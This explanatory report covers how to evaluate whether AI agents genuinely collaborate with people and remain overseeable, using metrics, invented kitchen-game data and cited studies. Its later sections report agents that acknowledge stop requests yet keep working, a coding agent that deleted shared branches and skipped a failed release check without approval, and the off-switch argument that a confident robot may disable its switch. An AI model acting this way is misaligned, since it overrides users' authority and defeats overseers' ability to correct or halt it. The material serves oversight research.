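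*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a real example of a vague question. A user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for two years. Two agents each ask the user one question. The first asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the agent gives the wrong number. The second asks which period the user means and gives the right number.

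Fewer human turns can be a sign that an agent anticipates the person well. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a simulated user on mathematics, programming and writing. Encouraging the model to ask more clarifying questions lowered its task score in all three. Training it to predict the user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before showing it raised scores and cut the number of user replies by 8% in programming and 17% in writing.

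An agent may also have good reason not to ask a person if it can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) lets agents running GPT-6.1 Sol choose between searching documents about a purchase and asking a person with limited time. Before counting a decision not to ask as bypassing the person, an evaluator should check what the agent could have learned elsewhere and what resources that would have taken.

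Clarifying questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with an assistant's help. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the participant's instructions. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to let errors through in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered.

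These recommendations followed the preferences people had just expressed, so people had some reason to feel understood. But they also felt understood about requirements that the assistant had broken. An evaluator who relies on ratings, or takes a lack of corrections as a sign of good work, will overrate an agent that asks questions.

### Agents that call on people

Some systems put the agent in charge and let it call on a person as it would call a search engine. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe each person to the agent by their capabilities (such as judgement or creativity), information (such as private facts and preferences) and authority (what the person has to approve). The agent breaks the task into parts and decides which ones need the person.

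The study compared this arrangement with the ordinary one, in which people lead and use the AI as a tool. Thirty-two people took part, half planning trips and half writing story outlines, and each worked for 15 minutes under each arrangement. Both versions ran on GPT-4o. Performance was better when the agent could call on people. On the travel task, where AI tends to be strong, participants also reported a lower workload with that arrangement.

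The gain is evidence that the arrangement as a whole helps, but it doesn't show that the agent used each answer, since an agent could also do better by organising the work well. The researchers also told the agent to echo what people said, encourage them and use emoji and humour. If the ordinary version lacked these instructions, people may have felt more engaged because of the agent's manner. However, the design makes message tests easy because each call's request and reply are recorded. An evaluator can substitute a different reply, run the agent from that point and see which calls affected the trip or the story.

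### Initiative and the fate of each party's work

Initiative entropy, which Wu and colleagues take from *Collaborative Gym*, measures how evenly the participants drive the work forward. A judge labels each step as taking the initiative or reacting. If pᵢ is participant i's share of the initiative steps and n is the number of active participants, then

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

With two participants, H is 1 when they take the initiative equally often and 0 when only one of them does. H is 0.47 whether the agent takes nine initiatives and the person one, or the person takes nine and the agent one. Evaluators should therefore report each participant's share alongside H to show who was leading.

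The score doesn't measure responsiveness either. Under the judge's rules, asking an important question is an initiative and answering it is a reaction. An agent that asks about everything it needs and follows every answer would score 0 if the person never volunteers anything. If a person keeps correcting an agent that ignores the corrections and continues with its own ideas, the score could be close to 1, because both are taking the initiative.

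Another approach is to follow each contribution and see what becomes of it. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, recorded 115 hours of work by 50 professionals from 40 occupations, who used Claude, and other AI tools if they wished, on problems from their own jobs. Two annotators labelled what people did with 692 of the AI's outputs. People adopted 65.9% as they were, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Hayati and colleagues call the first two shares retention rates:

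R(adopt) = adopted / (adopted + modified + rejected)

R(modify) = modified / (adopted + modified + rejected)

These rates measure the agent's influence on the person, whereas the test with the simulated analyst measured whether the agent retained the analyst's judgments. A high rate may mean that the agent understood what the person wanted, or that the person didn't check.

The recordings also show that an agent can miss much of a person's response. An architect asked Claude for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in a separate design program, keeping the zoning but correcting the route through the lobby. Claude couldn't see these changes, so anyone testing its responsiveness would first have to show it the revised plan.

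Models are poor at predicting what people will do with an AI's output, even with recordings of the work. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Their estimates of how satisfied people were with the collaboration correlated with the real ratings at only 0.38 for GPT-6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Evaluators should be cautious about replacing people's ratings with a model's estimates.

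An evaluator could also apply the retention rate in reverse, to measure how much of the person's work the agent keeps. If someone rewrites 40 lines of a shared document and 34 survive the agent's next revision, the agent has kept 85% of them. Language-model agents often rewrite whole passages, so they can undo a person's edits without disagreeing with them. But an agent that never opened the document would keep 100% of the edits, so the evaluator should count only passages the agent had reason to revise. The evaluator should also rerun the revision without the person's edits to see whether the agent would have written the same lines itself.

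## Combine the measures into a judgement

Any one of these measures can mislead, so an evaluator has to read several together. The example below shows how, using invented data for two agents, A and B, in a kitchen where cooperation is optional.

### Two agents with the same score

Twelve people each play five games with each agent, and half of them start with agent A. The evaluator treats the first game with each agent as practice. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) does the same in its study of 241 people playing Hanabi. The table averages the other four games, and its teamwork scores are the players' ratings from 1 to 7.

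| Person | Score with A | Score with B | Offers A took up | Offers B took up | Teamwork with A | Teamwork with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 130 | 8% | 78% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 0% | 41% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 21% | 85% | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 115 | 110 | 12% | 62% | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 120 | 135 | 25% | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 105 | 95 | 0% | 35% | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 125 | 125 | 10% | 74% | 5 | 5 |
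| 8 | 120 | 115 | 4% | 70% | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 135 | 145 | 17% | 88% | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 | 6% | 52% | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 130 | 130 | 14% | 81% | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 115 | 115 | 3% | 84% | 4 | 5 |
| **Average** | **120** | **120** | **10%** | **70%** | **4.5** | **5.0** |

The average scores are equal, but a small sample can hide a real difference. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* against concluding that there is no effect just because a result isn't significant. An evaluator can instead choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out a difference that large. Here the evaluator chose 10 points, or half a soup per game. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to 4.4 points, well inside that limit, so the scores are equal for practical purposes.

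The evaluator then collected four more figures:

- **Solo score:** each person played alone and averaged 40 points.
- **Idle partner:** each agent played with a partner that stood out of the way.
- **Human-to-agent influence:** the evaluator returned to 60 moments per agent, five from each person's games, when someone put an onion on the counter. The agent ran 20 times with the onion there and 20 times with the person still holding it.
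- **Agent-to-human influence:** in extra games, a program decided at random, 240 times per agent, whether the agent left a dish beside the person. The evaluator recorded whether the person then went to the pot.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with people | 120 | 120 |
| Score with an idle partner | 115 | 60 |
| Idle-partner score plus a person's solo score | 155 | 100 |
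| Offers taken up | 10% | 70% |
| Agent goes to the counter, with and without the onion | 9%, 6% | 65%, 10% |
| Human-to-agent influence | 3 points | 55 points |
| Person goes to the pot, with and without the dish | 56%, 44% | 70%, 30% |
| Agent-to-human influence | 12 points | 40 points |
| Perceived teamwork | 4.5 | 5.0 |

### What the figures show

Agent A bypasses its human partners. It scores almost as much with an idle partner as with an active one, uses only one in ten offers, and behaves nearly the same whether or not someone offers it an onion. People who can make two soups alone add only a quarter of a soup to its total.

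The two solo scores add up to 155, but A's teams score only 120. People may have wasted time offering onions that A ignored, or the kitchen may be too crowded for two cooks who each make whole soups. The evaluator can ask people to make their own soups alongside A in a few games. If those teams score close to 155, the ignored onions explain the loss, and if they stay near 120, crowding explains it.

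Agent B cooperates. Its score falls by 60 points when its partner is idle, and 40 of those points come from soups the person could have made alone. The other 20, or one soup per game, probably come from working together, although B might also do badly with an idle partner because it never trained with one. The reruns are stronger evidence of cooperation because they change only what the person did, and B responds to that change.

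The agents' influence on people is less certain. With 120 trials for each action, the 95% interval is about −1 to 24 points for A, so A may or may not influence people, and about 28 to 52 points for B. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because trials with the same person resemble one another.

The agents' ratings differ by only half a point on average, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.01. An evaluator who had only the scores and ratings would have judged A and B to be about equally good partners.

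*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a similar pair of agents. In it, 287 people caught moving targets alongside agents with different strategies. The "Ignorant" agent disregarded which target the person was chasing, while the "Omit" agent left that target to the person. With up to 15 targets on the screen, teams with either agent scored about the same. But when people chose between two agents they had played with, they picked the Ignorant agent 23% of the time and the Omit agent 62%.

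These people did notice the difference, perhaps because they could see the agent take targets they were heading for. But they also preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, so their choices weren't purely judgements of responsiveness. The Omit agent doesn't show mutual dependence either, because it kept out of people's way but could catch targets without them.

### Five patterns and their rivals

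Most results won't be as clear as those for A and B. The table lists five patterns, each with another explanation for the same figures and a test that would help decide between the explanations.

| Pattern | Typical figures | Rival explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Same score with an idle partner, few offers taken up, human-to-agent influence near zero | The offers were useless, or the agent couldn't perceive them | Give the person something the agent needs, and confirm that the offer reaches the agent |
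| Passive following | High human-to-agent influence, agent-to-human influence near zero, little done with an idle partner | The person was usually right, so following was the best choice | Have the person make some requests that would harm the task |
| One-way steering of the human | High agent-to-human influence, human-to-agent influence near zero | The agent knew more, so it made sense for it to lead | Give the key information only to the person |
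| Busy exchange without benefit | Many hand-overs or messages, influence both ways, score no higher than working separately | The pair is still learning, or time ran out before the work paid off | Add sessions, lengthen the games, and compare with games where exchange is impossible |
| Mutual dependence | Offers taken up, influence both ways, score higher than working separately | Both parties react to the same events | Change one party's action while keeping everything else the same |

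You can't identify **passive following** from an acceptance rate alone. Li and Nakahara split their simulated analyst's decisions by whether the agent's proposal was good. As they raised the analyst's tendency to accept from 0 to 1, the share of bad proposals it accepted rose from 0 to 1, and the share of good ones it rejected fell from 1 to 0. The same calculation works for an agent responding to a person's requests. An agent that follows 90% of the good requests is following passively if it also follows 90% of the harmful ones, but is using judgement if it follows only 10% of them.

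Good ratings don't rule out **one-way steering**, because people may enjoy being led well. The agent that Sheng and Paleja trained to steer its team generally got better ratings than the other trained agents on several of four qualities: fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work.

The results of Biswas and colleagues show **busy exchange**. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams of a person and COLE averaged 6.29 non-constructive pairs of actions per game, more than three times their number of constructive pairs. Where cooperation was required, they averaged 2.87, about a quarter of their number of constructive pairs. Counting all exchanges together would have hidden most of this difference.

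A person and an agent can seem to show **mutual dependence** when they are only responding to the same circumstances. Research on couples calls this common fate (Kenny, Kashy and Cook, *Dyadic Data Analysis*, 2006). An evaluator who has only recordings can check for it by pairing a person's actions in one game with the agent's actions in another game that started the same way. If these false pairs look as well coordinated as the real ones, shared circumstances are enough to explain the coordination.

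B's figures show influence in both directions, but not necessarily in the same exchange. *Socioduality* (2026), a framework for studying human-AI interaction, has a stricter standard. It counts three moves in a row only if the second responded to the first and there is evidence that the second helped shape the third. To apply this to B, an evaluator could take moments when B collected a person's onion, make B ignore the onion in half of them, and see whether the person offers another.

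### How many people, games and reruns

Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* found that 12 people was the most common sample size in papers at CHI 2014, a conference on human-computer interaction. Whether 12 is enough depends on the measure. When 12 people each play with both agents, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from person to person). In the example, the gap in offers taken up is 4.4 standard deviations, so 12 people are plenty. The gap in teamwork ratings is 0.6, and detecting it would take about 22 people.

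The pair of person and agent should be the unit of analysis. B took up 90% of person 5's offers and 35% of person 6's, so the rate describes the pair as well as the agent. Repeated games with one person need the same kind of correction as ratings from teammates. If n people each play k games and the correlation between one person's games is ρ, the games are worth

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 48 scored games with each agent are worth about 19 if ρ is 0.5. Averaging each person's games first, as in the table, avoids treating them as 48 separate results.

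All 12 people played with the same trained copy of B, so the results describe only that copy. Supporting a claim about B's training method would require testing several copies, each trained from a different random starting point.

Rerunning many moments is better than rerunning a few exhaustively. With 20 reruns of each version, chance alone can shift the measured influence at one moment by up to about 31 points either way. Averaging over 60 moments reduces this error to about 4 points.

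On a small budget, the minimum is:

1. a solo run for each party and a run with an idle partner
2. a record of each usable offer and whether the agent took it up
3. reruns of the agent with the person's offer removed
4. a short questionnaire for the person

The idle-partner games and the reruns need no people, and the record of offers comes from games people play anyway. This list leaves out agent-to-human influence, which takes the most resources to measure in the example. Without that measure, an evaluator can still distinguish A from B, but not mutual dependence from passive following.

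### Fix the thresholds first

An evaluator who decides what counts as "few offers taken up" after seeing the results can make almost any agent pass or fail. Li and Nakahara set their target for chart quality from separate pilot runs, which they left out of the results. For a kitchen test, the evaluator can compare the agent with two scripted ones, one that ignores every offer and one that takes up every usable offer. The evaluator could decide in advance, for example, that an agent bypasses people if its human-to-agent influence is reliably less than a fifth of that of the second scripted agent.

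The threshold has to be completely specified. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people in a bargaining game that labelled some human players as AI. Players with that label earned about 18% less in mixed groups. The study tested whether this penalty changed when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. The researchers had set the smallest change of interest in advance at 0.20 standard deviations, or £0.071 per round. The 90% interval ran from −£0.072 to £0.057, so it extended past the threshold by £0.001. The conclusion depended on which standard deviation they used to convert the threshold into pounds. Setting a threshold directly in points or soups avoids that choice.

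### Check that the measures agree

Two measures of the same property should give similar results. In the example, B took up 70% of offers in the recorded games and went to the counter in 65% of reruns with an onion there. A's figures were 10% and 9%. If B had gone to the counter just as often without the onion, its high uptake would have come from a habit of going there rather than from responding to the offers.

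Among people playing with B, those whose offers it used more often gave it higher ratings (a correlation of 0.87). If that trend also held between agents, the 60-point gap in uptake would have produced a ratings gap of about 2.7 points, but the actual gap is 0.5. The correlation may arise because skilled players both had more offers accepted and enjoyed the game more. A strong correlation across people therefore doesn't prove that ratings can be used to distinguish a responsive agent from an unresponsive one.

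Published scales can have a related problem. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents a 14-item scale of how cooperative a partner seems. When 94 people played Hanabi, they rated human partners 4.1 out of 6 on average, an agent with rules based on human play 3.7, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning 2.4. The scale is very consistent (a reliability of 0.93), but its scores also correlated with ratings of the partner's competence, at an average of 0.74 across the studies. A skilled agent that works alone might therefore score high on cooperation.

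The correlation between people's ratings and the team's score also varies between studies. Siu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between game score and perceived teamwork, which fell to 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study of 119 participants, an adaptive agent improved both the team's score and people's ratings. An evaluator can't assume that either measure will predict the other in a new task.

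### Why a single index is hard to defend

It is tempting to average everything into one collaboration score. But suppose three agents have these levels of influence, in percentage points:

| Agent | Human-to-agent | Agent-to-human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows whatever the person does | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Steers the person and ignores them | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Responds to the person and influences them | 30 | 30 | 30 |

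All three agents have the same average. Using the lower of the two figures would single out the last agent, but the other two would both score zero despite their opposite faults.

For some measures, there is also no agreement on whether a higher score is better. A's 115 points with an idle partner are a weakness if the agent is meant to use people's help, but a strength if the person may have to leave halfway through.

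The weights are also a problem because they can determine which option ranks first, as they did with collaboration and solo work in Li and Nakahara's experiment.

Someone who has to choose one agent can more easily justify setting a minimum for each property that matters in the task, then ranking the agents that meet every minimum by team score. If the minimum for offers taken up were 50%, A would fail and B would pass, and anyone who disagreed could see which requirement to dispute.

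## Judge what bypassing people implies for oversight

An agent that ignores offers of help might also ignore a person who corrects it or tells it to stop. Human oversight is people's ability to understand what an agent is doing, correct it and stop it. In the kitchen example, agent A scored almost as much with an idle partner as with an active one, so its task gave it little reason to pay attention to anyone. That is a reason to test how it responds to oversight, but a cooperation test can't replace an oversight test.

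### Why an agent that needs nobody might not defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot's incentive to defer to a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, and in the basic version the human always makes the right choice.

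Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

advantage = min( E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) )

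The first term is how much waiting gains over switching off (3 in the example), and the second is how much waiting gains over acting immediately (1.5).

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table allows for human error. It gives the highest error rate at which waiting is no worse than acting, if the human is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

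| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting | Highest tolerable human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

If the human never makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting for them falls to zero as the robot becomes certain, but never below zero. A robot that is certain gains nothing by avoiding the human or by waiting, so any penalty for waiting makes it better to act immediately. If the penalty is 0.1 points, the robot should wait at 95% confidence and act at 99%.

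The concern about bypassing people follows from this. An agent that is sure it knows what people want gains nothing by consulting them, and the same may be true of an agent that can find out another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about U, and that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

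### Why low dependence doesn't settle the matter

People make mistakes, and then deferring can be the wrong choice even for an agent that wants the best for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

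advantage = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices closely track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that with an imperfect human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

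Designers can't fix this by making agents as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Agents can also learn to defer without working out whether deferring leads to a better outcome. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, gave twelve language models instructions to act and accept a lower payoff, and instructions to wait and give up a higher one. Seven models mostly obeyed both kinds and cited the instruction as their reason. The off-switch game doesn't model such an agent, because its robot defers only when it expects a better outcome. Developers can also directly train agents to consult people. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains its Claude models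 to ask when a task is ambiguous.

Finally, the robot in the game needs the human's judgement rather than their labour. An agent that can cook six soups alone may still be unsure whether anyone wants soup, while one that needs a person to supply the onions may be certain about the menu and keep cooking after the person says to stop. An agent's dependence on a person to complete the task can vary separately from its willingness to defer to them, so an evaluator has to measure both.

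### Information, corrections and requests to stop

A person in the kitchen might give the agent information (the guest wants tomato soup), correct it (it has made the wrong soup and should start again), or ask it to stop cooking. Information and corrections usually raise an agent's score, while stopping usually lowers it. Training on a shared task reward can therefore produce an agent that responds well to information and corrections but badly to requests to stop.

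*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use new information and corrections. Agents worked on 165 web tasks, and a simulated user interrupted them with an update 60% of the way through, except in comparison runs. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% without the update. When the user corrected a mistake in the request, it completed over 50%, while most models completed almost none without the correction. Opus 4.5 therefore used both kinds of input, but the study didn't test whether it would stop when asked.

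Other models respond to one kind of human input but not another. In HAS-Bench's programming tasks, GPT-4.1 asked nearly perfect questions but acted on only a fifth of the feedback on its work.

Requests to stop also differ in whether they arrive before the agent starts a task or partway through it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check a server's condition. In some runs, a login notice told AI agents to withdraw before starting. In others, a notice in the output of the agent's second command told it to halt.

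| Model | Withdrew when told not to start | Stopped when told to halt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Each model did better on a different test. An agent has some reason to ignore commands in a program's output, because attackers can plant instructions there. But when Munirathinam put the request to stop in the conversation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acknowledged it in all 20 runs and stopped in none. They typically finished the job and then mentioned the request. These are old models on a harmless task, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that acknowledging a request to stop isn't evidence that an agent will stop.

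More recent models comply more often, though not always. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and let the agents check whether each request came from their trusted operator. In sessions from real software developers, a Qwen model failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. Non-compliance reached 2.7% for direct requests to stop but only 0.3% for requests that cancelled the task, perhaps because cancelling removes the reason to continue.

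Agent B in the kitchen example responds to offers but might still finish the soup after a person tells it to stop, while agent A, which ignored nearly every onion, might stop immediately. The result of a cooperation test therefore doesn't establish whether people can oversee an agent.

Rerunning an agent with a changed message already tests how it responds to information. The other two responses need tests of their own:

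- **Correction:** reject a finished piece of work, say what is wrong, and check both the revision and whether the same error returns later.
- **Stop:** interrupt while the agent still has work left that would raise its score, and count its actions after the request, apart from those needed to leave things safe.

The stop test also needs control runs with ordinary messages at the same points, because an agent that halts after any message would otherwise pass.

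Some forms of control don't need the agent's cooperation. A clinician who overrides an AI's proposal decides the treatment whether or not the AI responds. Munirathinam also tested a program that sat between the agent and its tools and ended the run when a halt arrived. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when stopping was up to the agents. The perfect result follows from the design and holds only while the agent works through tools the operator controls.

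### When bypassing is harmless and when it is a warning

People delegate routine work to avoid taking part in it. If an agent tidies a project's formatting overnight and the owner can undo every change in the morning, the lack of human input is not a concern. Software practitioners set similar limits on what agents may do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other requests, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative access.

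Ignoring a correction is more worrying than ignoring an onion, because someone who rejects a piece of work has made their wishes clear. If an agent acknowledges a correction and then repeats the error, correcting it doesn't work as a form of oversight, even if its final score is high.

Another clear warning is an agent taking irreversible actions without approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two such incidents with its coding agent. When a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of a project, the agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In the other incident, a check failed before a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond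 what the user had authorised. Nobody had a chance to object because the agent could do these things without anyone's help.

Averages can hide these cases. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic classed 0.8% as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. An agent could consult people about 99% of its actions and still take every irreversible one without asking. An evaluator should therefore report separately what share of irreversible actions had prior approval. HAS-Bench's safety measure comes close to this.

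Correct results don't show that an agent followed the rules, either. *AgentLTL* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.60 between following the required procedure and getting the right answer, across 84 combinations of model and task type. Occasionally a model broke the rules and still got the right answer, though some models also followed the rules and got it wrong.

### How often people approve and interrupt

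In Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

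Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that go wrong more often. The data come from one company's product, and Claude itself classified the reasons. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, but these frequencies don't show that it asked at the right moments.

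Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost every request if almost all of them were safe.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may reject more, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

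Since August 2026, that classifier has replaced most permission requests by default in new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Approval rates therefore cover a shrinking part of human oversight of this agent, and interruptions, plan reviews and checks of finished work matter more. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards.

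### Whether approvers know enough to decide

A person can approve an action without knowing what it will lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The traveller sees the price and approves, without learning that the connection has a 30% risk of delay or that a safer flight costs $50 more. The example is invented, but practitioners report similar gaps in understanding. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

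*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that these checks were incomplete. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

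In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks of the code, but their own tests produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One task involved a program that ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. People needed an idea of what could go wrong to oversee the agent effectively, so counting how often they inspected its work would have overstated how well they oversaw it.

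### Attention and skill

Bypassing people can weaken oversight even if the agent obeys every correction and request to stop, because people who contribute little may become worse at noticing when to intervene. The National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that people work more effectively when they are highly engaged.

People's attention can fade quickly after an obvious failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

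Asking for more approvals may weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. In its model, sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can let more harmful ones through. This result depends on how the model represents fatigue, but the falling detection rate among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. An agent that constantly consults people could therefore look cooperative but be harder to oversee than one that asks rarely and at the right time. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred to check in at key milestones.

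The evidence that working with an agent erodes programming skill is thinner, since it consists of users' impressions rather than measurements. Twelve of the same 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that their programming was getting rusty because AI wrote everything. The evidence that skill matters for oversight is clearer. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners 16.7%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If working with an agent erodes programming skill, practice at using agents may not make up for the loss.

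An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning people to work for several weeks with either an agent that involves them or one that does everything itself. Both groups would then look for planted errors in the same new piece of work. If the second group found fewer errors, bypassing people would have reduced their ability to oversee the agent, regardless of how the agent responded to them.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

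Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Many coding assistants and all cooking games fall outside the article, but its list of what overseers must be able to do is a useful guide for any test.

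| What the overseer must be able to do | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | Share of planted errors that people find |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | People's confidence when they have missed an error |
| Interpret its output correctly | Whether people recognise evidence of an error when they see it |
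| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Share of corrections that change the final result |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts safely | Actions after a stop request, and the state in which the system halts |

A system can meet every item on the list while doing all the work alone, and constantly exchanging work with people doesn't guarantee that it will meet the last one. Most of the items also concern the person as much as the system. For example, most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they had a working way to reject it.

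The National Academies describe similar conditions from a NATO working group, which adds that people need time to engage with the system and change what it does. An evaluator can check this by comparing how long people take to find a planted error with how long the agent takes to do something irreversible. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect. If an agent can delete a database within seconds of making such a mistake, people would press a stop button too late, so the agent needs approval before it acts.
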